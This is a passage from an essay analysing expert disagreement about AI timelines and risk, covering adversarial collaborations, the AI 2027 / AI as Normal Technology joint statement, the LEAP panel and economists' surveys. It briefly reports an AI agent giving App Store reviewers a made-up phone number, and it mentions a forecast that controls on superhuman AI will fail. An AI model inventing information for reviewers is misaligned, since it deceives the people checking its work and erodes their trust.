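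Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require tests before companies deploy AI systems. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect their view of the risk of catastrophe. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was dangerously powerful, and others that people had learned to control it. Settling the economic question would therefore leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

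### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues set out to test four explanations, and reached these verdicts:

- **The groups had not engaged with each other's arguments.** They found moderate evidence against this.
- **The groups expected different things to happen by 2030.** This explained little of the disagreement, at least on the questions tested.
- **The groups expected different things in the longer run.** They found substantial evidence for this.
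- **The groups had different worldviews that went beyond AI.** The discussions often pointed this way, but the project did not test it directly.

The evidence on engagement comes mostly from a survey at the end, in which participants listed the best arguments on each side. Each group's list of the other side's arguments closely resembled the other side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in their summary but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because they judged the resemblance themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some participants complained of misunderstandings. The worried group also spent less than half as long on the project as the sceptics, and there was no reading list for the sceptics' case comparable to the one for worry. The study is therefore better evidence that sceptics can study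 the case for worry without accepting it than that worried people can do the same with the case for scepticism.

The results for 2030 were weak, perhaps because seven years is too short to learn much about the rest of the century, or because the participants missed the best questions. The participants also gave no forecasts for several surprising events happening together, which could change people's views much more than any one of them.

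Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but their worldviews differed on which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a long series of things would have to go wrong for AI to kill everyone, while worried participants thought that people would survive alongside something more intelligent only if a long series of things went right. Each group can get a small probability for the outcome it considers unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of the steps it thinks that outcome requires.

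### Near agreement over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The organisers therefore asked about any of several very bad results of AI: human extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, or a world in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10. These are the groups' median probabilities:

| Very bad outcome from AI | Worried group | Sceptics |
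|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

Two changes produced this near agreement. The worried group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including less extreme outcomes by 2100 reduces the ratio to less than five, and also extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points, however, grows from 20 to 27 with the wider definition and falls to 10 only with the longer period.

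The agreement is easy to overstate. The category includes a surveillance state that people deliberately build with AI, which is very different from a future in which AI kills everyone. Nobody knows much about the year 2800, so a sceptic's 20% for the final eight centuries may reflect little more than ignorance.

Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045. Three of the eleven sceptics said never.

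Sceptics expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that dominates the world. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, compared with 4% in the worried group. Economists, engineers and political scientists study these questions, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not select participants by those fields. A project that did might find better cruxes, or at least produce better-informed disagreement about the length of the delay.

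### Twenty-two people, chosen for their views

With eleven people on each side, one or two different recruits could have changed many of the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly resampling their participants at random and ranking the cruxes again. A few questions stayed near the top, including the one about alignment researchers changing their minds, but the order of many others was mostly noise.

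Individual answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. Worried participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, which was lower than their forecast without any disasters. According to the documentation for *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, the same person's basic forecast of catastrophe could also differ from one crux to the next. Small differences between cruxes therefore mean very little.

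Because the study recruited through its funder's network, the worried group may also represent only one school of thought about AI risk, and other schools might have offered different arguments and cruxes. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the domain experts in the worried group, recommended reading for the sceptics, and supplied one of the sources of experts for the question sessions. Its researchers were also supposed to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. There is no sign that the foundation steered the results, and asking well-connected people for names is a sensible way to find good advocates.

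Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, while everyone in the worried group was a domain expert, so the study can't separate the effect of being worried from the effect of being a specialist. The organisers looked for people whose estimates were below 1% or above 10%, so only four of the 22 started with an estimate in between. People in the middle might have been easier to persuade or better at explaining each side to the other. Because the organisers chose the two groups for their disagreement, the medians of 20% and 0.12% can't be taken as the views of specialists and forecasters in general.

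The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the 2024 version's subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls". The new wording fairly describes what happened to people's forecasts, but the project was more successful at finding out what the disagreement was about, which a pooled forecast could not have done.

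### Using AI to organise the argument

Much of the effort in an adversarial collaboration goes into working out what the two sides disagree about and which test might distinguish their views. In the 2023 collaboration, this took about 35 hours of moderated calls and hundreds of candidate questions. Language models can now do part of this work.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models in a dispute about perception. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of a crowd. Two camps of researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate it more when the minority in the picture is also a minority where they live. The models extracted each camp's claims from the published debate, organised them and suggested experiments. The researchers refined those suggestions into two experiments,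 which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities.

People did overestimate the share of minority faces, and overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence about the main hypotheses. Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the convergence may have had nothing to do with the AI. An experiment could answer the camps' question within months, which is probably the more important difference from the project on existential risk.

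In disputes about AI, a language model could still help by drafting hundreds of possible cruxes, checking that people's conditional forecasts are consistent, and finding pairs of people who disagree about how likely an event is. Mellers and colleagues also suggest that AI can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That may be harder when the dispute is about whether AI can be trusted, because a worried participant could reasonably object to an AI system framing the debate.

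## A joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The 2023 project found that people's expectations for 2030 explained little of their disagreement about the rest of the century. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, two rival forecasts about AI, largely fit the same pattern. Two years after the project, the two teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, found none, and published eleven points of agreement. Unlike the 2023 participants, they attached few numbers to their points, which made it easier to agree.

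### Two forecasts from April 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI could surpass people at almost everything. During 2027, AI systems at a leading company take over all the coding and then the rest of AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and the year ends with superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race ahead.

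The year 2027 was the authors' most likely date, not their median. At publication, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true but would have offered fewer specific hypotheses.

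Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view twelve days later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from invention to social change into four stages: new methods, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and the law. Better AI mainly speeds up the first. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, illustrates how slow the last can be with air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

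Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and Kapoor was his doctoral student, but they took the model of adoption in AI as Normal Technology from research on how innovations spread. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland is an experienced competitive forecaster. Their team relied on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback for AI 2027. The dispute is therefore not simply between computer scientists and social scientists.

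Kokotajlo had also written a forecast in 2021 of what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor considered its predictions about the technology eerily accurate but its predictions about social effects mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. That record suggests that knowing a technology well helps much more with predicting how it will develop than with predicting its social effects.

### How they wrote the statement

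In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, attended a two-day workshop on automating AI research, the subject of *When AI Builds AI* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They tried to find near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the authors together and wrote a first draft based on conversations with them. The others rewrote it several times, until everyone thought it represented their views.

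The magazine Asterisk published the joint statement on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, signed it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

Much of the text depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. The first five points are mainly forecasts, and each side added its own reservations:

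| Agreed forecast | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists | It may stop being normal somewhat earlier | Their framework could survive a gradual route to strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be normal | They think it more likely than not | It would mean their view had failed |
| AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some of these scores show how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't show that AI can do the job |
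| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | They only just agree, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | They don't expect it any time soon |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | The most important technology ever will follow soon after | AI will spread like earlier general-purpose technologies |

The other six points mostly concern policy. Nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so society needs other safeguards too. AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Developers should accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments should build their own expertise. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. Very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

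### What agreement on a forecast leaves open

The first two points are conditional forecasts. If both sides agree on the consequences of strong AGI arriving within ten years, and roughly on the consequences of it not arriving, their main remaining disagreement is about how likely it is to arrive in that time. That question is close to an ideal crux, but answering it could take ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not know that AGI exists even after someone has built it.

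The fourth point shows how people can endorse the same sentence for different reasons. Someone whose median is 2030 might give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, while someone who expects it late in the century might say 1%. Both can sign a statement that it will "probably not" arrive by then, but they should prepare for 2029 very differently. The *AI 2027* team signed because they thought their own scenario was somewhat too fast, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor signed because they thought the scenario's account of how AI changes the world was wrong.

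The agreement on policy is more useful. *AI 2027* supports outlawing secrecy because it predicts that AI that automates AI research will improve explosively. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles to prevent that, but think public oversight needs the same information anyway. A government can therefore protect whistleblowers without deciding which forecast is right. The list works partly because it leaves out measures that make sense under only one of the forecasts, such as halting AI development.

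### Sorting the remaining disagreements

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, developed a way to classify such disputes. They had language models extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast and label each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgment. The models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled everything else.

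In a revised version from September 2026, which covers episodes up to March of that year, they compared how often each type of premise occurred with how often it was at the root of a disagreement. Definitions account for the small remainder in each column:

| Type of premise | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: root disagreements | Jobs: premises | Jobs: root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
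| Causal belief | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Speakers talked a lot about current facts but seldom disagreed about them. On both topics, most root disagreements were about what causes what and what will happen. Values mattered more in a third debate, about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine. The method is limited because the speakers were guests on one podcast, and most never had the chance to answer each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but sorting disagreements into types is harder than extracting arguments.

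Applying the same categories to the joint statement gives a similar picture. Most of the disagreement comes from two causal questions. The first is whether AI can speed up its own development. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI can do AI research by itself, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This difference explains most of the disagreement about dates. The second question is whether people could control very capable AI without first giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible, while *AI 2027* predicts that such controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

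Definitions matter more in the joint statement than in the podcast debate on existential risk. For Narayanan and Kapoor, strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together, so no company could complete it in a laboratory. A system that passed every test at OpenAI might therefore count as strong AGI for Kokotajlo but not for Narayanan and Kapoor.

The term "human ability" causes similar confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be as good at forecasting as anything could be. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant trained people with tools, including AI tools, so in their view he had answered a different claim. Alexander has since reported that AI forecasters have succeeded, which counts against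 the prediction but doesn't settle how AI compares with a well-equipped team.

The two sides also disagree about the present, including how fast people are adopting AI and how well benchmark scores reflect its usefulness. Researchers could settle much of this with better measurements. The two sides show little sign of a moral conflict, although Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. This makes the prediction harder to test. If institutions adapt slowly because governments followed Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, the outcome won't show whether AI would otherwise have overwhelmed those institutions.

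Narayanan and Kapoor warned in September 2025 that mixing the two views might produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, and that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be completely wrong than slightly so. If so, averaging the two sides' dates for strong AGI would describe a future that neither side expects.

### A year later

Kokotajlo's group moved its forecasts in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised that figure to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important measure was how much AI was speeding up its own development, and that by the group's estimate this speedup was only 17% of what the group had predicted.

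By April, however, Kokotajlo expected faster progress, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He had moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slowed down, all of them now expected AI to become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human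 researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown.

That last milestone is very close to strong AGI, so barring a slowdown, at least some of *AI 2027*'s authors can no longer accept the joint statement's fourth point. Their change of mind relied heavily on one uncertain estimate: METR would not have been surprised by any rate of progress from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But three months earlier, even the authors' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

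Both sides also expected, as part of the fourth point, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That now looks doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Claude had a human collaborator, and some people wouldn't count mathematics as science, but AI still has more than two years to prove the prediction wrong.

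Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main thesis. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published on the same day that the other group called for a pause, announced STABL, a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will mostly determine how fast society changes. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they criticise people who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe.

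Their attitude to self-improving AI has shifted a little. In 2025 they said it was not a crux for them, though they admitted they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on STABL's research agenda.

### The missing shared indicator

In the joint statement, the two sides promised to keep working on metrics to show which future was approaching. By early December 2026 they had apparently not published any, and each side was still mostly measuring what mattered under its own theory.

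The closest thing to a shared indicator is CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues launched it in April 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, with 17 researchers, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*. In the first test, an agent built a simple breathing app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention because it couldn't find its login details. It also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number.

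A later test bears more directly on the dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day and, in one case, left more than half the budget unspent. The original authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. This evidence is preliminary because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions.

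The result is also compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI research consists of steps done one after another, and that AI now does 41% of the work instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research would then go about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.59). If AI never learned to do the remaining 59%, the speed-up would stop there, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If AI came to do 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast. So both sides could accept the 1.7 figure and still disagree about what comes next. A better indicator would track how quickly the share of the work that only people can do is shrinking.

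Narayanan may have named another test. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In a similar example from the joint statement, none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. But they didn't say how often an assistant would have to succeed, or how much its success would change each side's views.

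An adversarial collaboration could settle such details. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position could influence how they run their tests. They say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

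## Putting the same questions to economists and AI specialists

The two camps behind the joint statement still have no shared way to tell whose forecasts are more accurate. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey, could provide part of what they need. Since June 2025, its organisers have regularly put the same numerical questions to computer scientists, economists, people in AI companies and policy researchers, so that they can score the answers later. Narayanan is one of the researchers behind it. Karger and colleagues, whose survey produced the forecasts of employment in 2050, also tried to measure whether economists and AI specialists disagree mainly about the technology or about its effects on growth and jobs.

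### A panel of 339 experts

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited 339 experts, seeking the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About half of the computer scientists and almost four fifths of the economists are professors. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The monthly surveys will continue until 2028.

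On many questions, panellists give a range as well as a central forecast. For example, they forecast what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024, with a 75% chance that it would be at least 9%.

Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's ranges into one distribution for each question. Across the questions, 49% of the spread came from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from differences between people. For example, a quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter thought they would bring in less than 10%.

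A person's field explained very little of this. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. With groups of this size, the comparisons could easily have missed modest differences, but the results still count against the stereotype of the sceptical economist and the enthusiastic AI employee, at least for forecasts of what AI will do. The first surveys included much less about what would follow if AI became extremely capable.

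### Two disputes about what the answers meant

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", as the best description of AI progress when questioned in 2030. An early headline from the panel presented their answer, 23%, as the probability they gave to "rapid" progress by 2030. The pseudonymous critic titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

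The chance someone gives to rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel they expect to say "rapid". Suppose someone expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to say so if it isn't. If this person thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, they should predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A person with the same opinion of the panel who predicts a share of 23% must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

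The organisers had a good reason for asking the question indirectly. Nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody decides in 2030 whether it happened, and a panel vote would decide that. But the question came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. The organisers corrected their wording, but the 23% remains hard to interpret because they can't know how many others misread the question. Asking for the plain probability as well as something that can be scored, as titotal suggested, would have avoided the problem.

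The other dispute was about the fifth survey, whose results came out in February 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post, the organisers called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on automated forecasting.

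Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected to that word. The full report said that many respondents didn't think the milestone would mean much, but the blog post left this out. Superforecasters had noted that the human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and that many questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. New AI systems also take the test every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

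Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in how people see them, but its complaint was fair. A reader who saw only the dates would have thought that superforecasters were the most impressed by AI, when some had given an early date because they thought the test was flawed. Their date may still prove too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the organisers announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

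### How the forecasts changed in 2026

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated the first survey's question about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

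Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups therefore roughly halved in nine months, although they don't debate each other as part of the surveys. In the 2022 tournament, four months of debate had left the superforecasters slightly further from the experts' original view of extinction risk. News about AI may do more than debate to narrow the gap, at least on how important the technology will be. Individual answers moved in both directions, however, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

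The same survey produced a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the chance that they would agree by 2050 was 50%, and by 2065 it was 75%. If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier conditional date of 2047. The organisers reported no earlier answers to this question, so it can't show whether the panel's timelines have become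 shorter.

Superforecasters again expected a nearer-term milestone sooner than the experts did. The survey asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that any system could do with 80% success took a human expert an hour and a half, and the median expert in the survey expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

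The ninth and tenth surveys, in May to July 2026, asked what would happen in worlds where AI progress by 2030 had been slow or rapid. The figures for the median expert come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
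|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

A global catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The same experts expected rapid progress to save many lives but also to make such a catastrophe five times as likely. They didn't expect it to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In most scenarios, forecasters expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.4 out of 10 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040.

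Experts were no longer more worried than superforecasters about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues ran the economic study from October 2025 to February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They looked for economists who work on AI or on growth and technology, as well as famous economists, including Nobel laureates. All the economists needed a doctorate in economics or a related field.

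Karger and colleagues sent about 2,200 invitations, including duplicates, to people in AI companies, and fewer than 30 took part. They weighted the answers so that the respondents would better match the people invited. Weighting can correct for characteristics researchers know about, but people who answer a long survey about AI may also find the subject unusually important.

The survey described three possible states of AI in 2030, and told forecasters to think of what AI could do and not how widely people used it:

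- In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

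The average economist gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. The 14% can't be compared directly with the panel's 23%, because this study asked for probabilities. The groups had similar expectations of AI progress. AI specialists gave a combined 62% to moderate or rapid progress, economists 61%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%.

All-things-considered forecasts were fairly conventional. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that most official and private forecasters expect. The forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was more unusual, at 58.3% compared with the 62.2% that the Congressional Budget Office projects.

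Under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in 2050 and participation of 55.0%. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939. Karger and colleagues report that economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Growth of 3.5% a year instead of 2.5% would make the economy about a quarter larger by 2050.

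These changes would be large, but they are surprisingly modest for a world in which machines outdo people at most work. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than 3.5% a year was 1992–2001. Besides slow adoption, economists cited an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres as limits on growth. Several doubted that any developed economy could keep growing at 10% or more, because none ever has. Some respondents who expected high growth questioned the measure, because it is unclear whether production in outer space would count as American GDP.

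The median economist was also very unsure. The 80% intervals under rapid progress, which should contain the true value four times out of five, ran from 1% to 7% for growth in 2050 and from 45.5% to 61% for participation. The panel's experts were more optimistic when they answered a similar question in the summer of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The median economist in the earlier study gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 7%. The surveys covered different countries and people, so it isn't clear how much of the difference reflects a change of mind.

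Economists and the public disagreed more about policy than about AI. Only 13.7% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists most often supported retraining for workers whose jobs AI threatens (71.8%). They thought retraining would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point if AI progressed rapidly, but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law.

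### Splitting the spread of forecasts into three parts

Forecasts for 2050 differ widely. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of the forecasts into parts with different causes.

Imagine picking a forecaster F at random, then picking a scenario S using that person's own probabilities, and finally picking a value Y, such as growth in 2030, from that person's range for that scenario. The variance of Y is the sum of three terms:

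Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(Y | S, F)]

E means an average. The first term is the part due to which scenario occurs, because average forecasts differ between scenarios. The second is disagreement within a scenario, where people assume the same AI progress but expect different results. The third is each forecaster's uncertainty about their own answer.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030. They bundle the slow and moderate scenarios into one:

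| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

Together, they give rapid progress a 25% chance. A supplies four fifths of that probability, so the combined forecast under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. Under slow or moderate progress it is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The three terms follow from these figures:

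1. **Which scenario arrives:** 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.
2. **Disagreement inside a scenario:** The variance between A's and B's expected values is 0.64 under rapid progress and 0.04 otherwise, so the term is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19.
3. **Uncertainty within forecasters:** 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.

The scenario accounts for 89% of the total spread of 6.05, disagreement within a scenario for 3%, and the forecasters' own uncertainty for 8%. If real experts were like A and B, finding out how fast AI would progress would remove most of the spread.

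Among all the experts, each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 44.7% of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, and disagreement among forecasters about the same scenario accounted for 51.5%. Less than 4% was due to which scenario occurs.

The median economist's answers show roughly why. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, and participation in 2050 is 55.0% with rapid progress and 58.3% overall, then participation without rapid progress must be about 58.8%, a gap of 3.8 points. The variance due to the scenario is then 0.14 × 0.86 × 3.8², or about 1.7. But the median economist's 80% interval under rapid progress is 15.5 points wide, a variance of about 37 if the distribution is normal, so an economist who knew that rapid progress was coming would still be very uncertain about participation.

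### Do experts mainly disagree about economics?

Karger and colleagues conclude that expert disagreement comes mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of very capable AI, and much less from beliefs about how fast AI will develop. Part of that conclusion is stronger than it looks, but another part goes beyond the survey's evidence.

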